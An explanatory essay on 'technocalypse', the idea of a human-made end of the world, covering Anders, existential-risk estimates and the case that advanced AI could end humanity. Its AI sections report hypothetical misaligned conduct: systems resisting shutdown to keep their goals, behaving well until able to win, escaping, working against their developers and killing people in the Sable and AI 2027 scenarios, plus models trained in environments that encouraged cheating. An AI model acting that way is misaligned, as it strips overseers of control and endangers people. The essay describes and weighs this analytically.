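# Technocalypse: the idea that technology will destroy the world, and its use in the debate on AI risk

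## What technocalypse means and how it differs from other ends of the world

A technocalypse is the end of the world, or of humanity, through something that people have built. Nuclear weapons became the first serious example in 1945. Engineered disease and extreme climate change came later, and in the 2020s much of the public argument has moved to artificial intelligence. The idea's vocabulary comes from religious prophecy and much of its reasoning from the scientific study of extinction, but it does not fit very well into either tradition.

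### A rare word with two meanings

The word "technocalypse" is rare. It joins *techno-*, from the Greek for art or craft, to the ending of *apocalypse*. Informal or short-lived terms with the prefix are common and often disparaging, according to *techno-*, an entry in the online guide to word parts Affixes, which gives "technostress" as an example. A similar word, "robopocalypse", is in at least one dictionary, where the entry *"robopocalypse" meaning in English* defines it as an end of the world caused chiefly by robots and labels it science fiction. Writers who take the idea seriously usually choose another name. *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), an essay in the magazine Palladium, uses "techno-apocalypse", Ruby Thelot's essay for the Social Science Research Council uses "AI apocalypse", and in conversation most people say "AI doom".

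The most substantial work to carry the name is *TechnoCalyps*, a three-part documentary by the Belgian artist and filmmaker Frank Theys. Its subject is transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind. The catalogue entry from Argos, the media-art organisation that distributes the film, dates it to 2006, while a film-export sheet from Flanders Image gives 2004 as the year of production. Theys first surveys genetics, artificial intelligence, robotics, implants and nanotechnology, then sets advocates of a transhuman future against its opponents and asks when that future might arrive. The last part, which Argos lists as *The Digital Messiah*, turns to religion and covers scientists who describe their research in metaphysical terms and theologians who have begun to take an interest in it.

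In Theys's film, the end of the world means that humanity loses its leading place in history. According to Docville's festival programme note, *Technocalyps*, the common aim of all these technologies seems to be the creation of "higher, transhuman forms of life". That could happen without anyone dying in a flood or a fire. Humans could be surpassed, merge with their machines, or live on as a minor species. Some of the people Theys interviewed, including the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, looked forward to this change. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) still names the same two men as the sources of what she calls a techno-utopian dream, and a line of criticism reads AI as a religious story for that reason.

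Later popular use of the word drops the hope. Allerin's *Technocalypse* (2018), a post on a technology company's blog, is evidence only of how people use the word. It lists five ways in which technology could end the world "as we know it": a collapse of communications, a financial breakdown, a mass blackout, an attack on networked devices such as the safety systems of a nuclear plant, and the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence. In the first four, machines stop working or work for an attacker, and people who depend on them suffer. Allerin acknowledges that most of these disasters would not threaten human life directly. Only in the singularity could machines destroy or enslave humanity. They might instead leave people behind to pursue higher goals, an outcome close to what Theys describes.

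"Technocalypse", a rare word, can mean either an end in which something greater replaces humanity or one in which everything simply breaks down. Both ideas appear in the debate over AI, usually under other names.

### An end with nothing after it

The first meaning is closer to that of the older word, *apocalypse*, which comes from a Greek verb that Merriam-Webster's *Apocalypse* translates as "to uncover, disclose, reveal". In the Jewish and Christian writings called apocalypses, a prophet sees what God has in store, including a disaster that makes way for a perfected world. The old sense still appears occasionally in secular writing. One essayist for the Society for Cultural Anthropology recalls reading climate reports in the summer of 2013, concluding that business as usual would almost certainly end civilisation, and experiencing this as a revelation in the literal sense of the Greek.

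Millenarianism is the belief that a coming upheaval will end the present order and begin a perfected one. A Palladium essay uses it to show what is new about fears of a techno-apocalypse. Millenarian movements expected Christ to transform society into a permanent utopia, whereas people who fear a techno-apocalypse expect technology to destroy society, with no utopia to follow. The essay grants that both beliefs seem to have remarkably similar psychological effects on the people who hold them.

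The philosopher Günther Anders (1902–92) had worked out this difference much earlier, while thinking about the atomic bomb. His central term in *Apocalypse without Kingdom* (Anders, 2019, English translation) is the "naked apocalypse", a downfall that leads to no new and better state of affairs, no "kingdom". He went through possible precedents and argued that almost nobody had ever conceived of such a thing, apart from natural philosophers who speculated about the heat death of the universe.

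Believers in progress held the opposite view, a kingdom without an apocalypse. They thought the world would improve by itself, so no catastrophe had to come first. Communist revolutionaries did expect a catastrophe, the revolution, but it made sense to them only because a classless society would follow. Anders calls even the nihilists of the nineteenth century "good old nihilists", almost optimists, because they wanted to annihilate God and the accepted values but never considered that the world itself might disappear.

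Critics objected that Anders was borrowing religious language to make a political problem falsely terrifying. He answered that the atomic apocalypse is the literal one and that the theologians' apocalypse is, in hindsight, the metaphor, because no real threat of the world's ending existed before 1945, however sincerely the prophets believed in one. Anders counts two thousand uneventful years as proof that the Christian expectation was imaginary, yet insists that the uneventful years since Hiroshima prove nothing about the bomb. He can hold both positions only because the warheads exist and anyone can say how they work. That distinction is reasonable, but it means that the case for any particular technocalypse depends on the account of how it would happen.

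According to Brewer's *Apocalypse-Blindness and Insight* (2026), philosophers concerned with extinction and existential risk are currently rediscovering Anders.

### Extinction, existential risk and global catastrophe

Those philosophers have replaced "the end of the world" with terms that are easier to work with. An existential risk, in the definition that Nick Bostrom made standard, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses nearly the same idea in *The Precipice* (2020). *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020) quotes his definition of an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which can take the form of extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a dystopia that nobody can ever undo. In such a dystopia everyone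 may be alive and well fed, but they have lost the future they might otherwise have had.

A global catastrophe does worldwide harm, but humanity can recover from it. Covid-19 is a recent example. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord called it the biggest global disaster since the Second World War. He said that it may have killed more than 25 million people, but that it was not an existential risk.

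There is a wide gap between a global catastrophe and human extinction, because humans are hard to exterminate. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, sets out what extinction would require. A catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in all the environments people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. People would also have to be unable to learn about the threat and respond to it. By this standard, most of Allerin's scenarios are global catastrophes at worst. A year-long blackout would be appalling, but some people would survive it.

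Theys's scenario is harder to classify. If machines or altered humans replace the present species, an admirer will say that humanity has fulfilled its potential, while an opponent will say that it has thrown that potential away. The definition doesn't settle the disagreement, because what counts as realising humanity's potential is a question of value, and the guests in the film disagree about it.

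### Causes and routes

The simplest way to classify ends of the world is by their cause. The cause can be divine, as in the Last Judgment; natural, as in the impact of a large asteroid; or technological, meaning something people made. When researchers speak of anthropogenic risk, meaning risk that people cause, they mostly mean the technological kind.

Human conduct matters in a divine apocalypse too, since the end often comes as a punishment for people's guilt. Anders distinguished this from the nuclear bomb, with which people manufacture the end themselves and are guilty of doing so.

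The line between technological and natural ends of the world is less sharp. A small asteroid could explode over a tense region and be mistaken for a nuclear attack, and a disease that would once have died out in one valley can now spread by aeroplane. A solar flare is natural, but it would have done little harm to a world without power grids. An end should count as technological if most of the danger would vanish without the technology, even if a natural event triggered it.

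Technology could do it by several routes, and they call for different precautions:

- By accident. A laboratory makes a virus more transmissible in order to study it, and the virus gets out. Ord describes the record of escapes from such laboratories as much worse than people realise, and says that credible investigations of the origin of Covid-19 split about evenly on whether it began that way.
- By deliberate use. Governments fight a nuclear war with weapons that do exactly what their designers intended.
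- As a side effect of ordinary use. Billions of people burn fuel to keep warm and get to work, and the climate changes beyond what societies can bear. Nobody wants the warming.
- Through a system that acts on its own. An AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, a condition known as misalignment, and takes control away from them.

In an accident, a war or slow damage to the climate, the technology has no goals of its own, and the disaster results from what people do with it or fail to do. A misaligned AI system would make the harmful decisions itself. This is why many people see AI as a different sort of threat, and why others find that threat implausible.

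AI could also end the world in ways other than that last route, however. In September 2026, after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic had resigned with a public warning, Broad and Metz listed current fears in the *New York Times* article *AI could possibly end humanity*: a bioweapon attack, a global drone war, the detonation of a nuclear bomb, and a slower end in which AI hoards the world's economic resources and deprives people of food, housing and medicine. Only some of these require a malicious human. Ord made a similar point about language models, which could help people with bad intentions engineer a pathogen. In that case the model is a tool, and the danger is an ordinary deliberate attack that more people have become able to carry out. Anyone who claims that AI could end the world therefore still needs to explain how it would happen.

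### What sets the technological kind apart

A technocalypse differs from an asteroid impact because people cause it and can therefore choose not to. This makes it a moral and political subject, and Anders made that central to his argument. He contrasted the early Christians, who had to explain to the faithful why the end had not arrived, with people today, who have to stop it from arriving.

Holding back from a dangerous technology sometimes works. The world's carbon emissions no longer follow the worst of the standard scenarios, the one on which many of the direst climate predictions rested, and Ord credits this partly to what people did about the danger. The number of nuclear warheads fell for decades after 1986. But Anders saw that holding back has a limit, since people who dismantle a weapon still know how to build it. He argued that even if humanity avoids the catastrophe again and again,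 it will go on living in "the time of the end", because it will always be able to bring the end about.

It is also hard to refrain from using dangerous technology because, unlike an asteroid, it is nearly always useful. Fossil fuels heat houses, and Ord describes the researchers who make pathogens more dangerous as well-meaning people who hope to prevent pandemics. The companies that build AI compete to sell products that people want. Ord worried in his talk that a race between the largest technology firms would push laboratories into riskier releases and make it harder for them to stop if they decided their own systems were too dangerous. The benefits come early and go to particular buyers and sellers, while the risk is spread over everybody, including people not yet born. A group can therefore drift towards a disaster that none of its members would choose.

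Finally, nobody has a long record by which to judge the danger. Unfamiliarity alone distorts judgement. James Hammitt, the director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people "tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones". So people may fear AI too much, or they may equally have grown too comfortable with nuclear weapons, which have existed since 1945. Anders described people who reason that the world has lived with the bomb this long and that the most dangerous years came at the beginning, so "the exam is already behind us". He thought they were confusing "not yet" with "never". Whether he was right depends on how much a given period of survival can prove, which can be worked out.

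### How much survival proves

The best attempt to estimate the risk of human extinction from natural dangers is *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019). It starts from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived all natural hazards, known and unknown, for at least 200,000 years. Listing the hazards and adding up an estimate for each would leave out any that nobody has thought of.

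Suppose the risk of extinction is the same every year, and call it *p*. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of surviving *T* years in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *T* times. If *p* is large, a long run of survival would be a freakish piece of luck. So pick a level of luck that seems too great to believe in, say a 10% chance, and ask what yearly risk would have required it:

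(1 − *p*)^*T* = 0.1, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.1^(1/*T*)

With *T* = 200,000, the upper bound is about 1 in 87,000 per year. If the yearly risk from nature were higher, humanity would have had less than a one-in-ten chance of surviving this long. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors treat this as a bound that probably holds. For near certainty, they use the risk at which the chance of survival would have been one in a million, which is roughly 1 in 14,000 per year. The genus *Homo* goes back about two million years, and counting from there lowers both bounds tenfold.

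Now run the same sum for the technological age. The first nuclear weapons date from 1945, which gives a record of 81 years.

| Record of survival | Years | Yearly risk that gives a 10% chance of surviving so long | Yearly risk that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
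| Since 1945 | 81 | 1 in 36 | 1 in 6 |
| A technology ten years old | 10 | 1 in 5 | 3 in 4 |

These numbers are upper limits. Surviving the 81 years since Hiroshima cannot rule out any yearly risk much below 1 in 36, though the true risk could be a thousand times smaller, or nearly zero. A yearly risk of 1 in 36 is enormous and would leave humanity about a 6% chance of lasting a century, while 1 in 87,000 would add up to a risk of only about 1 in 870 over the same period. For a technology that has existed for a decade, survival so far is almost no evidence that the yearly risk is low.

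Anders was therefore right about the logic, at least for risks below a few per cent a year. He was wrong if he meant that years without a catastrophe are no evidence at all, since they are evidence against the view that the bomb gives humanity an even chance of extinction every decade.

An old objection to arguments of this kind is that only survivors can make them. If humanity had died out 100,000 years ago, nobody would be here to do the calculation, so our long record of survival may be weak evidence about the risk. This bias is called an observation selection effect, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues spent much of their paper on it. They modelled the time a species needs to develop language, writing and science, and asked what survivors would see if the extinction rate were high.

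If extinction risk were high, species that survived long enough to develop science would usually look back on a short history. For example, if species typically went extinct after 1,000 years and science took a million years to develop on average, nearly all of the few species that developed it would have done so very fast, and they would look back on about 1,000 years of history. Humans look back on 200,000. Even assuming that scientists take extremely long to appear raises the ceiling on extinction risk by less than a factor of two, from 1 in 87,000 to around 1 in 53,000.

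They admit that the defence fails in one case. If a species always takes close to 200,000 years to become scientific, with no possibility of being early, then every survivor will see a long record however dangerous the world is. They find this implausible because biology and culture involve chance. They also cite archaeological evidence that modern human behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, while artwork and advanced tools appear in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago. If some groups could be 100,000 years ahead of others, the timetable was not fixed.

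The bound is also consistent with evidence that doesn't depend on human survival. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once in six million years. The only apparent exception is very large volcanic eruptions, which by a recent estimate happen about every 17,000 years, more often than the stricter ceiling would allow if each one killed everyone. They evidently don't, since human communities in South Africa thrived before and after the most severe eruption of the last two million years, about 74,000 years ago.

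None of this applies to dangers that people's ancestors never faced. The paper explicitly covers only risks that have stayed constant or declined, and technological risk has done neither. This weakens even the loose ceiling of 1 in 36, because that figure limits the average risk over the past 81 years, and the arsenals of 1946 were tiny. A new weapon next year would have no track record.

The paper uses the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to suggest how much higher the human-made risk might be. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If the lower figure is right, and one nuclear war in a thousand would lead to extinction through nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, then the risk for that year was about 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times the most cautious upper limit on natural risk. Both inputs are uncertain, since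 Kennedy's odds were one man's impression and the one in a thousand is an assumption. Ord himself later said that, with current arsenals, there is no known scientific pathway from all-out nuclear war to human extinction. The example shows how little it would take for a human-made risk to exceed the natural ones, but not that one has.

### One philosopher's numbers

Without a record to go on, any figure has to be a judgment. The most quoted estimates are Ord's in *The Precipice*. He put the total risk of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6, with nearly all of it coming from human-made rather than natural causes.

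Ord's separate estimates were 1 in 10 for AI that is not aligned with human values, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. MichaelA, who reviewed these and Ord's other estimates, found three of them surprisingly high relative to the rest. He tentatively suspected that one of the three, the figure for other environmental damage (such as overpopulation and biodiversity loss), was too high. The other two were for vaguer categories, 1 in 50 for a mixed group that includes dystopias and nanotechnology and 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers. He didn't lean towards a higher or lower figure for either of them.

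Ord warned readers not to take his estimates as completely objective, and said that each could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA thought even that margin was suspiciously narrow, given how little data exists on these risks, apart from asteroids. It is also unclear what Ord's largest estimate, the 1 in 10 for AI, includes. He concentrates on a system that seizes control of the future, but also mentions a gradual handover of power to machines and the deliberate misuse of AI, without saying whether the estimate covers them. If it does not, his total for AI ought to be higher.

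Ord has not officially changed the figures since. In his 2024 talk he said that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. On climate, he cited lower expected emissions and a narrower range of scientific estimates for how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide. On nuclear weapons, he cited the war in Ukraine, a collapse in funding for arms-control work, and the expiry, due in February 2026, of the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals. On AI, he thought that the race between companies had made the risk worse and that new interest from governments had reduced it. He gave no new numbers because, he said, the old ones were round and none had changed much.

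Other researchers reject assigning such probabilities, especially for AI. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, reposted in 2026, argues that the probabilities aren't based on any validated model or method, and that putting a number on a guess makes it look like more than a guess.

Humanity's survival so far cannot settle this dispute. Ord's 1 in 6, spread evenly over a century, is about 1 in 550 a year, roughly 160 times the ceiling on natural risk. Had humanity run that risk every year since 1945, it would still have had an 86% chance of reaching 2026 intact. If the risk were zero, the chance would have been 100%. These probabilities are so close that eight decades without a catastrophe should barely shift anyone's opinion from one estimate of the risk to the other.

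## The view that advanced AI could end humanity

People who think advanced AI could end humanity mean literally that everyone could die or that people could permanently lose control of their future. They argue from how such systems work, because eighty years without a catastrophe prove little about a new technology. Many of them build AI for a living, and they describe the danger as an unsolved engineering problem.

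### How the argument runs

The oldest part of the argument comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and so on, until human intelligence was far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to let people control it. Researchers now usually call this process recursive self-improvement. The rest of the argument would still apply if AI overtook people slowly, though people would have more time to notice mistakes.

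Good's condition is hard to meet because AI companies train a system rather than writing its goals line by line. A computer repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers in a network so that the system scores better on its training tasks. Many different goals could lead to the same scores, and nobody can yet tell from the numbers which goal, if any, the system has acquired. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the problem, has long compared this with evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors leave more children, including a taste for sugar and sex, but people now use artificial sweeteners and contraception to satisfy those desires in ways that do not serve reproduction.

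Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a more mundane failure in a CNN interview in September 2026, quoted in Mint's *World has to work together*. He said that when the company looks back at how it trained a misbehaving model, it finds that "oops, we included some environments that encourage the models to cheat".

Suppose a very capable system has acquired a goal that its makers did not intend. Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that a few intermediate aims would help it achieve almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping its goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring resources. He called this instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the first of these aims with a robot whose job is to bring coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even without a survival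 instinct or feelings, the robot would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it could not then finish its task.

Bostrom's thesis is about what would be useful to a system, which depends on how strong the system is. If a weak system fought its operators, it would lose and they would retrain it, so it does better by cooperating, while a system that could win might do better by resisting. A misaligned AI could therefore behave well for years, so good behaviour is weak evidence of good goals.

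Yudkowsky usually explains why people would lose by comparing them to a beginner playing the best chess program, who can't say which moves will beat him but can be sure of losing. The world is messier than chess, and clever people often fail in it, but a superintelligence could still use ordinary means. It could break into computers, make or steal money, pay or persuade people to work for it, and design a pathogen. *Extinction of the human species* shows that humans are hard to exterminate. Unlike a virus or a volcanic winter, however, a superintelligence could adjust its plans to what people do and search for survivors.

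The last part of the argument is that there may be no second attempt. Engineers usually learn from failures, as when a bridge collapses and the next one is built better. With superintelligence, they can test only systems that are too weak to take over or have no opportunity to. The decisive test comes when a system first has a real chance to take control. If its goals are wrong then, nobody will be able to correct them.

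### The paperclip maximiser

In his most famous illustration, from 2003, Bostrom imagines a superintelligent system whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It acquires metal and energy because they let it make more paperclips, and it prevents its owners from switching it off because that would mean fewer. Eventually it turns the Earth, and then a growing region of space, into paperclip factories. People die because they are, in Yudkowsky's words, "made out of atoms which it can use for something else", even though the machine has not malfunctioned and has no hostility towards them.

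An AI may keep using up resources even if its goal is to make only a fixed number of things. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers a system whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips. After making them, it still can't be absolutely certain that it counted correctly. If nothing else matters to it, any tiny increase in certainty is worth having, so it may go on using resources to check its count and make spares.

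The example was meant to show that intelligence and goals are independent, so a brilliant system can pursue something worthless. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. The example was also meant to show that a harmless-sounding goal becomes dangerous if a sufficiently powerful system pursues it without limit.

Bostrom meant the story as a thought experiment, not a forecast. In it, the superintelligence understands its instructions and knows that its owners didn't want this outcome, but that knowledge gives it no reason to stop. In September 2026 the Irish Times carried a sceptic's retelling in which a stationery company gives the fatal order. That version sounds like a warning about careless wording. Yudkowsky has said he had a harder problem in mind, that developers don't know how to make a system adopt a goal of their choosing, however well they word it.

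The thought experiment assumes a machine that pursues one goal without limit, so it can't show that training will produce such a machine.

### Two accounts from 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, published the most uncompromising version of the case in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book concludes that the present path will "almost certainly" end the human species, according to a summary in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). The claim is limited to superintelligence built with anything like current methods and understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree on a worldwide ban before anyone builds it.

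They argue that the outcome can be predicted even though they don't know when or how it would happen, just as anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing the path of each molecule. The middle of the book is a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from the company that made it, acquires money and human helpers, and releases an engineered disease. They present this as one possible scenario, and expect a real superintelligence to find a more effective method.

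*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is much more specific. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over its approach to safety, the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as the company uses AI to speed up its AI research. By late 2027, OpenBrain's researchers have evidence that their best system is working against them, and the company has to decide whether to stop using it.

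The story then has two endings. In one, the company slows down and replaces the system with one that people can monitor. In the other, the company presses on because a Chinese rival is close behind. The AI does no obvious harm while it still needs human workers, and it helps build a huge economy of robots. In 2030, when people are only an obstacle, it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

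Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a date for the end of the world. In a note added to the website in November 2025, the authors explained that they had considered 2027 the single most likely year for the arrival of AI with general, human-level ability, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. A forecaster can think 2027 more likely than any other year and still expect such AI not to arrive that year. The title also did not refer to extinction, which occurs in only one of the story's endings, in 2030.

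### How the warning became public

For a long time, only a few hundred people debated whether advanced AI could end humanity. In March 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems, and over 30,000 people signed it. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google that May so he could speak freely about the danger.

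At the end of the same month, the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. People who disagreed on other questions could sign because the statement gives no probability, date or mechanism. Their signatures are therefore evidence that they took extinction seriously, but not that they accepted the argument above.

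Interest then faded. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy introduced an interview with Soares by saying that people had stopped talking about the end of the world.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had worked first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces the thread, in which he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". He added that this was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. He said they carry on because the companies are racing each other, and that people at Anthropic in particular believe nobody else will act responsibly,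 so they must get there first.

Coxon's position was narrower than many of the headlines suggested. He called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure on it but, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, he did not call it fake. He also said that private companies should not be making this decision alone. He told CNN, in an interview quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, that "right now there's no risk of extinction", because current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people on that scale. He feared a later system that improves itself faster than anyone can supervise.

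Coxon gives no probability of his own in the thread. Three days later, in an interview reported in TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026), he put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at 10% if the companies don't get things under control.

Coxon admitted that he was revealing no secrets, as Gizmodo noted, somewhat puzzled by the fuss. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, published in *Fortune*, Lichtenberg (2026) similarly noted how often people had said the same thing before. Yet the pseudonymous blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views of the first post within five days, against about 6 million for a well-known resignation from OpenAI in 2024. The blogger's explanation is that senior colleagues confirmed what the post said.

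Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his estimate, ">10% within the next decade", and his admission that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger also wrote that the risk from present models is low, but people who repeated his estimate rarely included this qualification. Samuel Marks, who leads related work at Anthropic, said that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

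Amodei responded on CNN a few days later. "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," he said, according to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*. He declined to give a figure, though the Irish Times took his remark as agreement with Coxon's 10%. He said there was "some chance" of things going wrong, that it was "not all that high", and that a single percentage makes the future sound like a roll of the dice. He preferred to talk about forks in the road, saying the danger is very low if companies and governments cooperate but could be higher than 10% if they don't.

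The two men did disagree about the remedy. Coxon thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities, whereas Amodei, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that weekend, asked for slower progress without a halt to training. paddo concluded that Amodei had given up nothing by agreeing. Coxon was more generous, calling the essay "a substantial step" towards the slowdown he wanted, as quoted in ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026).

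### "Will" and "could"

The press presents both Hubinger and Yudkowsky as people who think that AI will kill everyone, but their claims are quite different, as are several others that journalists often group together. Hinton told BBC radio in December 2024 that he saw a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within thirty years. In 2023, Bengio told Australian television that the chance of a catastrophe was about 20%, and he has since said that even 1% would be unacceptable. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance that AI could threaten job* reported an earlier figure of 25% from Amodei.

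| Who | Chance | Of what | When, or on what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Almost certain | Everyone dies | If anyone builds superintelligence by anything like current methods |
| Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | Within thirty years |
| Bengio | About 20% | A catastrophic outcome | No date |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
| Coxon | 10% | Human extinction | Within ten years, if companies don't change course |
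| Amodei (2025) | 25% | AI ends in disaster | No date |

The entries measure different things. A disaster need not kill anyone, and someone can be nearly certain that superintelligence would be fatal but still think the overall risk is low because they expect people to refuse to build it. Someone who is 95% sure that superintelligence would be fatal, but gives it only a 15% chance of arriving in the next decade, should put the risk for that decade at about 14%. That is consistent with Hubinger's "over 10%", so the 95% and the "over 10%" don't have to reflect a disagreement about how dangerous the technology is.

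Some of the disagreement is real, however, and it comes from the number of steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), divided the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

- People become able to build AI systems that plan and act strategically at a high level: 65%.
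- They have strong incentives to do so: 80%.
- It is much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use: 40%.
- Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage: 65%.
- This goes far enough to disempower nearly all of humanity, permanently: 40%.
- The result is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplied together, these probabilities come to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10%. He took the risk at each step seriously, but moderate doubts about a few steps quickly shrink the product. To be nearly certain of the conclusion, a person must be nearly certain of every step, since even five steps at 95% each give only 77%.

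Yudkowsky rejects this method, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People who break an event into stages tend to give each a modest probability and forget that, if the early stages happen, the later ones become much more likely. They also overlook other routes to the same end. He has a point, since an AI that fails to seize power in one way may succeed in another. But the objection shows only that Carlsmith's method can underestimate the probability, and gives no independent reason to put it near 100%.

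The smaller figures are open to the same objection as Ord's estimates. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, an engineer's reply to Hubinger, Gold (2026) points out that no field has a track record of predicting such an event. A single percentage also leaves out the differences between the paths at Amodei's forks. If the good and bad paths are equally likely and carry risks of 2% and 18%, the overall risk is 10%. It is also 10% if both paths carry a 10% risk, but then choosing between them would make no difference. For people who want to change the outcome, the gap between the paths is more useful than the average.

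### Plain words and apocalyptic ones

Most people who hold this view avoid the vocabulary of apocalypse, or try to. "The word doom is kind of silly," Coxon says in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), before pointing out that serious leaders in the industry are on record about the potential for human extinction. "Doom" suggests fate, while "extinction" names an event that may not happen, and holders of the view generally believe that people can still prevent it. Yudkowsky and Soares's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents the outcome as conditional.

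Amodei goes further. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, warned against "doomerism", by which he meant both believing that disaster is inevitable and thinking about the risks in a quasi-religious way. He told an interviewer that he feels obliged to speak about the risks "because we can have such a good world if we get everything right" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Anders would not have called that a naked apocalypse, because Amodei promises a kingdom to those who avoid the catastrophe.

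The tone is harder to avoid. Coxon told *Wired* that his colleagues at Anthropic talk about the "endgame" and "crunch time for humanity", and he used "endgame" in his own thread. When the marketing professor Scott Galloway accused people like him of catastrophising and "techno-narcissism", Coxon conceded that the criticism was fair, but Gizmodo still called him a "doomlord".

Yudkowsky and Soares are deliberately blunt because they think that, if everyone is going to die, softer wording would mislead the people who need to act. Coxon makes the same point in complaining about executives who "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". Someone who means the warning literally must either sound like a prophet or understate what they believe.

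### From a wrong goal to a lethal one

The argument is weakest where it moves from training that gives an AI unintended goals to an AI that kills everyone. Developers do get behaviour that they didn't want, but it doesn't follow that a system with slightly wrong goals will pursue one of them without limit, at the cost of everything else. People turn out differently from what their parents intended, and very few of them pursue a goal that way.

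How a system learns affects this risk. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, the computer scientists Cohen and Hutter argue that even very advanced systems trained to imitate people would probably not cause extinction. A good imitator of a person does what a person would do, and people don't usually seize control of the world. Cohen and Hutter answer six counterarguments, most of which rely on some part of the system developing its own aims and taking control of the rest. Pretraining, Coxon's old job, is largely imitation, since a language model learns to continue text that people have written.

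Holders of the view reply that companies no longer stop at training models to imitate people. After pretraining they use reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens whatever behaviour succeeds, whether or not a person would have done it. This pushes a system towards getting results, and the push grows stronger as companies seek agents that work alone on long tasks. Coxon's closing appeal to other researchers was about this kind of training, a "superintelligent RL run without a rigorous understanding of its mind". Cohen and Hutter's argument is compatible with the reply, because it covers one kind of algorithm and they allow that others might be dangerous. A good deal therefore depends on how much of the human character that a model picks up from text survives the later training, and nobody has a theory that predicts this.

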